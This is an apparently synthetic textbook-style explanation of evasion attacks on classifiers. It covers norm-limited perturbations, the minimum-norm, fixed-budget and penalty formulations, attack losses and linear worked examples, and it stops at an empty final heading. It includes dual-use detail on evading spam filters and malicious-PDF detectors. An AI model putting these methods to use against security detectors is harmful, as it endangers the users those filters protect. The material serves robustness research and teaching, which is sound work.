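# How evasion attacks on classifiers are formulated under limits on the perturbation

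## Evasion attacks, perturbations and norms

An evasion attack changes the input of a trained classifier so that the classifier gives a wrong output. For example, a spammer adds ordinary words to an advertisement until a mail filter lets it through. The chapter on robustness in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) opens with an example in which a researcher alters the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice, and an image classifier then labels it a wombat. Without a limit on the change, evasion would be trivial, since anyone can replace a picture of a panda with a picture of a wombat. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change, most often with a norm, which measures the overall size of a list of changes as a single number. The norm and the limit together determine which changes an attacker is allowed to make.

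### Classifiers, margins and perturbations

A classifier takes a feature vector, a list of d numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixel values. In a spam filter, a feature may record whether a certain word occurs in the message, and in a malware detector, it may count how often a certain keyword occurs in a file.

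The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 2.0 for cat, 1.4 for dog and −0.5 for frog. The margin is 0.6 and the prediction is right. If a change to the picture moves the scores to 1.5, 1.7 and −0.5, the margin falls to −0.2 and the prediction becomes "dog". A negative margin always means an error. With only two classes, many authors instead use a single score g(x), which is positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate". The attacker then tries to push the score of a malicious file below zero.

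The perturbation δ is the difference between the changed input and the original input x, so the classifier receives x + δ. Each entry of δ is the signed change in one feature. The changed input must also be valid. Image files commonly store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every feature lies in [0,1]. A pixel value of 0.99 can then increase by at most 0.01. Word counts also have a valid range, since they cannot be negative.

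### Threat models

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as "ostrich". *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, uses "error-generic" and "error-specific" for these goals and reserves "targeted" for attacks on a chosen set of inputs or users.

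Evasion happens at test time, after the classifier has been trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data and so changes the classifier itself.

An attacker with full knowledge has the trained model, including its parameters, and can compute how the scores respond to any change in the input. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. An attacker with partial knowledge knows roughly how the classifier works, trains a substitute on similar data, and attacks the substitute, hoping that the same inputs will also fool the original. Researchers who want a worst-case test usually assume full knowledge.

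The feasible set contains all perturbations that the constraints allow the attacker to use. In the standard case, a perturbation δ is feasible if its size is at most a budget ε and the perturbed input x + δ stays in the valid range.

### Four measures of size

The literature mostly uses four measures of a perturbation's size. The perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), which raises one feature, lowers another and leaves a third unchanged, has a different size under each.

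| Measure | Rule | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed features | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change | 0.4 |

Strictly speaking, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling every entry of a perturbation would double any true norm but does not change the number of changed features, which is what ℓ0 counts.

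The set of all perturbations with size at most ε is called a ball, whatever its shape. With two features, the ℓ2 ball is a disc of radius ε. The ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and at its corners both features change by the full ε. The ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, where one feature changes by ε and the other does not change. Under an ℓ0 limit of one feature, the ball is a cross made of the two axes, bounded only by the valid range of the features. Unlike the other shapes, the cross does not contain every point between two of its points. For example, (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) but lies outside the cross because it changes both features. In images, according to Biggio and Roli, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks tend to alter all pixels a little and look like a faint blur, while ℓ1 attacks alter a few pixels a lot and look like salt-and-pepper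 noise.

The same number means very different things in different norms. For any perturbation of d features,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞.

The gaps between the norms are small when d is 2, but they grow with d. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, about 1.74, and an ℓ1 size of 3,072 × 8/255, about 96. Its ℓ0 size is 3,072 because every value changes.

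Budgets matched at these figures still allow different perturbations. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could change only three colour values, moving each from 0 to 1, since √3 is about 1.73. With an ℓ1 budget of 96, the attacker could do the same to 96 values. Both perturbations have an ℓ∞ size of 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. Readers therefore need to know the norm, the scale of the features and their number to interpret a claim such as "robust at 0.5".

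*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) shows the same dependence on a larger scale. It proves that, for any classifier of n-by-n images and every class but one, all but a tiny fraction of the images in the class can be misclassified after a perturbation of limited size. A size proportional to n is enough in ℓ0 and ℓ1, while a size proportional to only √n is enough in ℓ2. However, the theorem covers every possible array of pixel values, and most such arrays look like static, so it does not establish how robust classifiers can be on photographs.

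### How the problem came to be posed

Biggio and Roli date the field to work on spam filters in 2004. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, who incurs a cost for each feature changed and gains from each spam message that gets through. The adversary's best move is the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost altered message that the filter accepts. They tested the idea on naive Bayes, a simple filter that adds up the log-odds of each word (a measure of how strongly it points to spam) and compares the total with a threshold. In one scenario, the spammer could only add words, up to a limit of 20. On a corpus with 481 spam messages, and with the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. A filter rebuilt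 to anticipate exactly this attacker missed 93.

That spammer knew the filter completely, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called unrealistic. Their spammer could only query the filter by sending test messages and seeing whether they arrived. Lowd and Meek measured the size of a perturbation as a weighted sum of the absolute feature changes, which is a weighted ℓ1 norm. For linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, they proved that a manageable number of queries is enough to find an evasion with close to the smallest possible perturbation. With continuous features, the attacker can get as close to the minimum as desired. With yes-or-no features of equal weight, the perturbation is at most twice the minimum.

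The median attack on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. These medians make the attacks look somewhat easier than they were, because they leave out the runs in which the search never found a starting point, 16.3% for one type of filter and 27.6% for the other.

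In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) were concerned instead that features might disappear after training, as when a camera's pixels die. They trained linear classifiers to withstand the worst choice by an imagined opponent who could set up to K features of each input to zero. Like an ℓ0 constraint, this limits the number of features changed.

By the early 2010s some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked such classifiers using the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Their attack repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the "malicious" score, and returns to the boundary of the feasible set whenever it leaves the set. On handwritten digits, with pixel values in [0,1], they made a linear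 classifier mistake a "3" for a "7" under an ℓ1 budget of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn 19 black pixels fully white. They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. A linear detector almost always failed after they added 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker who trained a substitute classifier on 100 files did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge of the detector.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image networks had learned, not to study security. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would move an image to a chosen class while keeping every pixel in [0,1]. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected large, meaningful alterations. The changes were almost invisible, and Szegedy and colleagues named the altered images "adversarial examples". These examples are still usually described as having perturbations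 with a small norm, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Research on spam and research on images arrived at nearly the same mathematics but limited the perturbation for different reasons. The size of δ represents the spammer's expense or the damage to the sales pitch in spam, and the visibility of the change in images. How well any norm matches human vision is an empirical question.

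### Failed attacks and proofs of robustness

A successful attack shows that the classifier is vulnerable at x, since anyone can check that x + δ lies in the feasible set and that the margin is negative. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because a classifier is robust at x only if every feasible perturbation leaves the prediction correct, and an attack tries only some of them.

Robust accuracy, the most common statistic in the field, is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after an attack. It gives only an upper bound on true robustness. If an attack causes a classifier to mislabel 40 of 100 images, true robustness is at most 60%, but it could be zero if a better search would find successful perturbations for the other 60 images.

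Random noise is the clearest example of a poor search for adversarial perturbations, and a tester who tries only noise can overestimate a classifier's robustness. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations they computed for particular classifiers, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%.

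More careful tests have misled people too. Šrndić and Laskov, who built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files in 2013, reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious examples, and attributed this "surprising robustness" to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli reject that explanation, arguing in effect that the attack was poorly suited to this detector, though it would have worked well against linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method to evade nonlinear PDF detectors.

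The gradient method can fail when a classifier's score is almost flat. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other detectors because their score barely changed across large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective that drew the search towards known legitimate files, and the attack evaded the networks as well.

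Showing that no attack exists requires an exhaustive check or a proof. Exhaustive checks are feasible only when there are few possibilities. With 100 yes-or-no features and at most two changes, there are 5,051 inputs to try, counting the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 each value can take 17 levels, or fewer if it is near the end of its range. This allows up to 17 to the power 3,072 perturbations, a number with about 3,780 digits.

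A proof can avoid checking every allowed perturbation by using the structure of the classifier. For the linear classifiers of Globerson and Roweis, the worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the correct answer, so sorting the contributions gives the exact worst case. Dalvi and colleagues have a similar shortcut for naive Bayes. Suppose that no change lowers a message's spam score by more than 0.5 per unit of cost, and that the spammer's total cost is limited to 20 units. The score can then fall by at most 10, so a message that scores 12 above the threshold is certain to be caught. No such simple calculation works for neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues described finding the exact smallest perturbation as a hard problem in general, and used an approximation.

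A proof also holds only for the feasible set it assumes. If the same spammer had 25 units, the bound on the fall would be 12.5, which is more than 12, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

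## Three ways to write an evasion attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker who wants a small change to cause a wrong output must manage both the size of the perturbation and the margin. The minimum-norm problem is to find the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fixed-budget problem is to minimise the margin while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. The penalty problem is to minimise the sum of the perturbation's size and a measure of the attack's failure.

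### The minimum-norm problem

Let s_j(x) be the score of class j for the input x, and let y be the true class. The margin of the perturbed input is

m(x + δ) = s_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} s_j(x + δ),

where the subtracted term is the highest score among the wrong classes. The untargeted minimum-norm problem is

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature i.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm. The condition on m requires an error, and the range condition keeps the input valid. A tie between the true class and another class counts as an error, because otherwise the attacker could always move a little closer to the tie and there would usually be no smallest perturbation. In practice, attacks commonly require a slightly negative margin so that the result is a definite error, as in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial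 Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019).

In a targeted attack, a chosen class t must win. The constraint then uses

m_t(x + δ) = max_{j≠t} s_j(x + δ) − s_t(x + δ),

which is zero or negative when no class scores higher than t. For the perturbed cat picture from the earlier example, which scores 1.5 for cat, 1.7 for dog and −0.5 for frog, the targeted margin is −0.2 if the target is dog but 2.2 if the target is frog. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of all the targeted ones. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, accordingly describe an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

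Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted ℓ2 version to test the assumption that an image network gives the same label to all images close enough to a training image. The smallest perturbation that changes the label measures how far this holds. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) define the robustness of a classifier at x as the size of the smallest untargeted perturbation. For a whole classifier, they divide this size by the ℓ2 length of the image and average over the data. An attack that overshoots the minimum therefore overestimates robustness, and they warn that this can mislead comparisons between classifiers.

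Carlini and Wagner wanted a demanding test for defences. They mainly tested defensive distillation, a training method that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks found an adversarial example for every image they tried, so the earlier attacks had failed because they were weak.

### The fixed-budget problem

In the fixed-budget problem, size moves into the constraints and the margin becomes the objective:

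minimise m(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature i.

The targeted version replaces m with m_t. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the two constraints merge into one interval per feature, from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). Biggio and Roli allow any lower and upper limit for each feature. The attacker can change only the object in a photograph by setting both limits of each background pixel to its original value.

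Biggio and colleagues chose this form because a detector's operator can move the threshold slightly to stop a malicious file that only just crosses it. A file with a score far on the legitimate side would still evade detection. Such a score also helps an attacker who works on a substitute classifier, because the real classifier's boundary may lie somewhere else.

Biggio and Roli later made this a general recommendation to use smallest perturbations for studying how sensitive a classifier is and confident errors for assessing its security. They object that tests with smallest perturbations support guarantees only about an average perturbation. This objection applies when a tester reports only the average. Suppose one classifier has minimum distances of 0.1 and 0.9 on two images, and another has 0.5 on both. Both average 0.5, but an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can fool the first classifier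 on one image and the second on neither. Reporting the distance for every image avoids this problem.

A minimum-norm attacker can also require more than a bare error. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting κ that changes the requirement from m_t ≤ 0 to m_t ≤ −κ, so the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that puts the target at least κ ahead of every other class.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the fixed-budget problem for adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked inputs. They choose the parameters θ to solve

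min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the feasible set and L is the training loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the true class little support. The maximum inside the brackets is a fixed-budget attack with L as its objective. At each step, the trainer attacks the current examples and then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked versions. The appeal is a guarantee: if the highest loss anywhere in S is low enough, no allowed perturbation causes an error. That guarantee needs the true maximum, however, and a search may stop below it.

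### The penalty problem

The penalty problem keeps only the range constraint:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ) subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature i.

The attack loss f is lower when the attack is closer to success, and c > 0 sets its weight relative to the size of the perturbation. Untargeted attacks can use f = max(m, 0), and targeted attacks can use f = max(m_t, 0). Both losses fall to zero when the attack succeeds. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that the search then only reduces the distance to the original.

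Szegedy et al. and Carlini and Wagner both used the penalty form to solve the minimum-norm problem. A constraint on the predicted label gives a gradient method little information because the label jumps from one class to another, whereas a loss changes gradually. Szegedy et al. multiplied the perturbation size by c instead of the loss, so a large c in their version corresponds to a small c here.

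If c is too small, the objective is lowest when the image is almost unchanged and the attack fails. If c is too large, the search finds an error but does little to keep the perturbation small. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and always succeeded with c above 1 but found larger perturbations as c grew. They therefore search for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest they found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. The true minimum was unknown, so these figures only compare the attack with itself.

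Each perturbed pixel must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping pixels after every step enforces this but can disturb optimisers that use momentum. Carlini and Wagner instead write each perturbed pixel as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies in that range, and optimise over wᵢ without a range constraint. They then round each pixel to one of the 256 levels used in a real image file. If rounding undoes a very small perturbation, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

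### How the problems are related

An exact fixed-budget attack on the margin succeeds if and only if the minimum distance r*, the size of the smallest untargeted perturbation that causes an error, is at most the budget ε. If r* ≤ ε, that perturbation fits within the budget, so the lowest margin within the budget is zero or negative. Conversely, if that lowest margin is zero or negative, the perturbation that achieves it causes an error and has size at most ε, so r* ≤ ε.

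An attacker can find r* with fixed-budget attacks by halving the range of possible budgets after each success or failure. Ten halvings locate a distance between 0 and 1 to within about 0.001. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes a similar family of attacks, which run a step of a fixed-budget attack, adjust ε, and repeat. Conversely, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) computes robust accuracy at every budget from one set of minimum distances. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs whose minimum distance exceeds ε, counting inputs that the classifier already gets wrong as having distance zero. Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks still return different perturbations, since a minimum-norm attack stops at the boundary and a fixed-budget attack goes as far past it as the budget allows.

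Every exact solution of the penalty problem also solves a fixed-budget problem. If δ_c minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), then it also minimises the loss f(x + δ) among perturbations within the budget ε = ‖δ_c‖. Any perturbation within this budget that had a lower loss would also have a lower penalty objective, which contradicts the choice of δ_c.

The converse can fail. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only three perturbations are feasible.

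| Perturbation | Size | Margin m | max(m, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no change) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −2.0 | 0 |

B is the smallest change that causes an error and also the best choice for a budget of 1. With the full margin as the loss, the penalty sums are c for A, 1 − 0.1c for B and 2 − 2c for C. B's sum is lower than A's only if c is above 0.91, and lower than C's only if c is below 0.53, so no value of c makes B the best choice. The same happens with one continuous feature if the margin falls at an increasing rate as the feature rises. It cannot happen when the loss and the feasible set are convex, meaning roughly that the loss has no separate valleys or outward bulges and the set contains every point between any two of its points. Then, for each budget where a larger budget would give a better result, some c gives the same solution as the budget.

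The truncated loss max(m, 0) fixes the problem in this example. The sums become c, 1 and 2, so B has the lowest sum whenever c is above 1. In general, if an exact solution to the penalty problem under this loss causes an error, no smaller perturbation does. Every perturbation that causes an error has zero loss, so a smaller one would have a lower sum.

Sources disagree on whether the penalty and minimum-norm problems are equivalent. Carlini and Wagner say they are for some c. Szegedy and colleagues claim exactness only for convex losses, and Vakanski (2024) calls the penalty version an approximation in the lecture slides *Evasion Attacks against White-box Machine Learning Models*. With the truncated margin, a finite c is enough whenever the loss stays above some fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest error. For example, if the multiple is 0.5 and c is 3, stopping 0.1 short of an error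 reduces the perturbation's size by at most 0.1 but adds at least 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 in weighted loss, so the total is higher than at the error. Networks with piecewise linear scores meet this condition on the valid range, provided that an error exists there. Carlini and Wagner's claim is therefore right for such networks if the solver finds the true minimum, and the approximation comes from solvers that do not.

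### Why the choice of loss matters

The link between budgets and distances depends on using the margin as the objective. Many attacks instead use cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The classifier converts its scores s_j, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax rule p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k). Cross-entropy is −ln p_y, where y is the true class, and it grows as the probability of that class falls. An untargeted attacker maximises it, and a targeted attacker minimises −ln p_t, where t is the target class.

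Cross-entropy does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. Suppose there are three classes, with the true one listed first, and an attacker can reach either of two outputs.

| Probabilities | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Difference-of-logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | correct | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | wrong | 0.80 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

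An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the correct prediction and misses the error. One who minimises the logit margin or the ratio finds it.

With K classes, any error has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, because the true class cannot have more than half the probability. Any output with a cross-entropy above ln K is an error, because the true class then has less than an equal share. Between these two values, the prediction can be right or wrong. With two classes the values are equal, and cross-entropy and the margin rank all outputs in the same order. With 1,000 classes they are 0.69 and 6.91. A nearly uniform output with the true class just ahead is correct but has a cross-entropy of about 6.9, while an error that gives the true class a probability of 0.49 and another class 0.51 has a cross-entropy of only 0.71.

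Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, base their argument on an example of this kind. They argue that cross-entropy suits the trainer, because making it low enough rules out errors, but that the attacker needs an objective that is high only when there is an error. They prove that optimising the margin exactly finds an error whenever the budget allows one. Their attack runs a separate search for each wrong class j, lowering s_y − s_j, and keeps the best result, so 1,000 classes require 999 searches per input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same argument against cross-entropy attacks, which can overestimate robustness even when the search is perfect.

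The difference-of-logits ratio divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

(s_y − max_{j≠y} s_j) / (s_(1) − s_(3)),

where s_(1) and s_(3) are those two logits. Some authors reverse the sign and maximise. The ratio needs at least three classes and a gap above zero. It always has the same sign as the margin, so an exact search with either one finds an error if there is one.

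The division removes the effect of scale. Suppose the logits are (5, 3, 1), with the true class first, and all the classifier's logits are multiplied by 10. Every prediction and the minimum distance stay the same. The margin rises from 2 to 20, but the ratio stays at 0.5. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit shrinks from about 0.13 to 0.000000002, which is so small that rounding errors can stall a gradient search. A weakness of the ratio is that it also depends on the third logit. If that logit falls from 1 to −5 in the original logits, the ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.2 even though the margin is still 2.

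A good attack loss has to identify errors correctly and also guide the search towards them. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 attacks against a digit classifier. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, but with random targets its perturbations were on average about a quarter larger than those of the truncated logit margin (4.35 against 3.47 in ℓ2). The same margin computed from probabilities has the same sign as the logit margin, yet it succeeded in only 44% to 74% of these attacks, depending on how the attack kept pixels in the valid range. Probabilities barely change near the original image and then change steeply near the boundary. With another loss based on the target's probability, the search needed an average c of about a million to move away from the original image, which was far too large once the slope steepened.

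### Why exact solutions are hard to find

For a linear classifier, the margin is simple enough that a formula gives the best perturbation under the common norms. For a neural network, the margin can have many local minima. Zhang and colleagues note that the fixed-budget problem has a non-convex objective and a simple convex constraint, while the minimum-norm problem has a simple convex objective and a non-convex constraint. They consider the fixed-budget problem easier because returning to a norm ball takes little computation whenever the search leaves it. The search can still end in a local minimum that isn't the best one.

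Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by starting a gradient attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar cross-entropy values. They concluded that gradient methods can solve the problem well in practice, but conceded that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. The experiment is good evidence that restarting the same search gains little. It doesn't show that a search on the margin would also fail, because the searches all maximised cross-entropy.

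The worst case is much harder. Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or not-B or C", is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time bounded by a fixed power of the list's length, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A small network can encode this problem as an evasion problem. Each statement becomes a feature that starts at 0.5, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets it take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For each clause, the network adds the three terms, counting not-B as 1 − B, and computes the shortfall max(0, 1 − sum). For each feature x, it computes the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The margin is the total of all these numbers.

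This margin is positive at the start and never negative. It reaches zero, which counts as an error, only when every feature is exactly true or false and every clause contains a true term. A method that always solved the evasion problem quickly could therefore solve the logic problem quickly too. The network needs only one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. The result concerns the hardest networks that someone could build, and the evasion problem may be much easier for a particular trained network.

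Exact solvers exist for ReLU networks. Suppose that the input a of a unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·b, z ≤ a − l·(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1.

These conditions force z = 0 if b = 0 and z = a if b = 1. Everything else in the network is linear, so under ℓ1 or ℓ∞ the attack becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. With 50 such units, there are up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, settings of the b variables. Solvers can rule out large groups of settings at once, but the time they need can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

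Most testers therefore rely on gradient attacks, which offer no such certainty. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, and Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for their attack only near a local optimum. The distance a minimum-norm attack finds is thus an upper bound on r*, just as the margin a fixed-budget attack finds is an upper bound on the lowest margin. Scionis and colleagues run many attacks on each input and keep the smallest distance, which tightens the bound but does not show how far away the true minimum is.

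An exact solver that runs out of time can still give a lower limit on the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Suppose the solver has ruled out errors for all perturbations of an image up to size 0.02, and an attack has found an error at 0.05. The classifier is then robust on this image at a budget of 0.01 and vulnerable at 0.06, but at 0.03 the answer is unknown. Attacks alone give no lower limit, so even a ranking of two classifiers by robust accuracy is uncertain.

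## How the norm shapes the best attack on a linear classifier

The formula for the best attack on a linear classifier gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It also shows which features to change, which depends on the norm. The best attack changes every feature with a nonzero weight under ℓ∞, but usually only one feature under ℓ1.

### The smallest perturbation

A linear classifier with two classes computes the score g(x) = w·x + b, where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Raising feature i by 1 changes the score by the weight wᵢ, and b is a constant. Suppose a malicious file has a positive score m, which serves here as its margin, and the attacker wants to lower the score to zero.

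A perturbation δ changes the score by exactly w·δ. Hölder's inequality limits this change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. When p = ∞, no feature changes by more than ‖δ‖∞, so the score changes by at most ‖δ‖∞ times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁.

If the attacker's budget is ε, then w·δ is at least −ε‖w‖_q, so the score falls by at most ε‖w‖_q. To lower the score from m to zero, the attacker needs ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p ≥ m, so the perturbation's size ‖δ‖_p must be at least m/‖w‖_q.

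To show that the attacker can reach these limits, take

δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ) · (|wᵢ| / ‖w‖_q)^(q−1),

where sign(wᵢ) is 1, −1 or 0. The products wᵢδᵢ add up to −ε‖w‖_q, the largest possible fall. For p between 1 and ∞, the size of δ is exactly ε because p(q − 1) = q. For p = ∞, the exponent is zero and the formula reduces to −ε · sign(wᵢ). For p = 1, the attacker spends the whole budget on a feature with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖∞. Setting ε = m/‖w‖_q then brings the score exactly to zero, so m/‖w‖_q is the minimum distance.

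*On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives both the distance and the perturbation in this way. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves the same limit on how far the score can fall, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the distance a normalised margin.

### An example with four features

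Let w = (3, −2, 1, 0), b = −0.1 and x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5), with every feature restricted to [0,1]. The score is 1.5 − 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 − 0.1 = 1.2.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of w | Smallest size | Perturbation | Changed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 1.2/6 = 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5) |
| ℓ2 | √14 ≈ 3.74 | 1.2/3.74 ≈ 0.32 | (−0.257, 0.171, −0.086, 0) | (0.243, 0.471, 0.314, 0.5) |
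| ℓ1 | 3 | 1.2/3 = 0.4 | (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) |

All three changed inputs are valid and score zero. For the ℓ∞ attack, for instance, the score is 0.9 − 1.0 + 0.2 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.

Under ℓ∞, the budget applies to each feature separately. Moving the first feature by 0.2 still leaves 0.2 for each of the second and third, so the attacker moves all three as far as allowed. The fourth feature has zero weight, so changing it would not affect the score.

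An ℓ2 limit applies to the sum of the squared changes, so each further step on the same feature uses more of the budget than the last. The best attack therefore spreads the changes across the features in proportion to their weights, here in the ratio 3:2:1.

Under ℓ1, a change of 0.1 uses the same amount of budget on any feature, however far that feature has already moved. This change lowers the score by 0.3 on the first feature, 0.2 on the second and 0.1 on the third, so the attacker changes only the first. If two features tied for the largest weight, any split of the budget between them would lower the score equally.

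Norms between these three give intermediate patterns. With p = 1.5, the changes are in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1. With p = 1.1, the second feature moves less than 2% as far as the first.

Changing one feature is also enough for an ℓ0 attack. The attacker can lower the first feature by 0.4, or raise the second by 0.6 to 0.9. Changing only the third is not enough, because it starts at 0.4 and would have to fall by 1.2. Lowering the first feature all the way to zero gives a score of −0.3 and still counts as one change.

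The formula can overstate what an attacker can achieve because it ignores the valid range of each feature. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.6, the attack it gives would lower the first feature to −0.1, which is outside the range. The best valid attack lowers that feature by 0.5 and spends the remaining 0.1 on the second, so the score falls by 1.7 instead of 1.8. Under ℓ∞, the attacker only has to stop each feature at the end of its range, since budget left unused on one feature can't be spent on another. For every norm, m/‖w‖_q is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation, because the range only removes options.

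The attack may also be required to leave the correct answer unchanged. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies this requirement when the true label also comes from a linear score, with weights w*. The attacker must leave this true score unchanged, so w*·δ = 0. The largest fall in the classifier's score is then ε times the minimum of ‖w − κw*‖_q over all numbers κ. In the example, suppose the true label depends only on the first feature, so w* = (1, 0, 0, 0). The minimum occurs at κ = 3, which leaves (0, −2, 1, 0). The minimum ℓ∞ size of the attack doubles from 0.2 to 1.2/3 = 0.4, and the attack raises the second feature to 0.7 and lowers the third to 0.

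With more than two classes, the distance to wrong class j is (s_y − s_j)/‖w_y − w_j‖_q, and the smallest of these distances is the minimum for an untargeted attack. Which class is nearest can depend on the norm. Suppose the true class's score is 1.2 higher than those of classes A and B, and the weight differences are (3, −2, 1, 0) for A and (4, 0, 0, 0) for B. A is nearer under ℓ∞ (0.2 against 0.3), but B is nearer under ℓ1 (0.3 against 0.4).

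### Why many small changes add up

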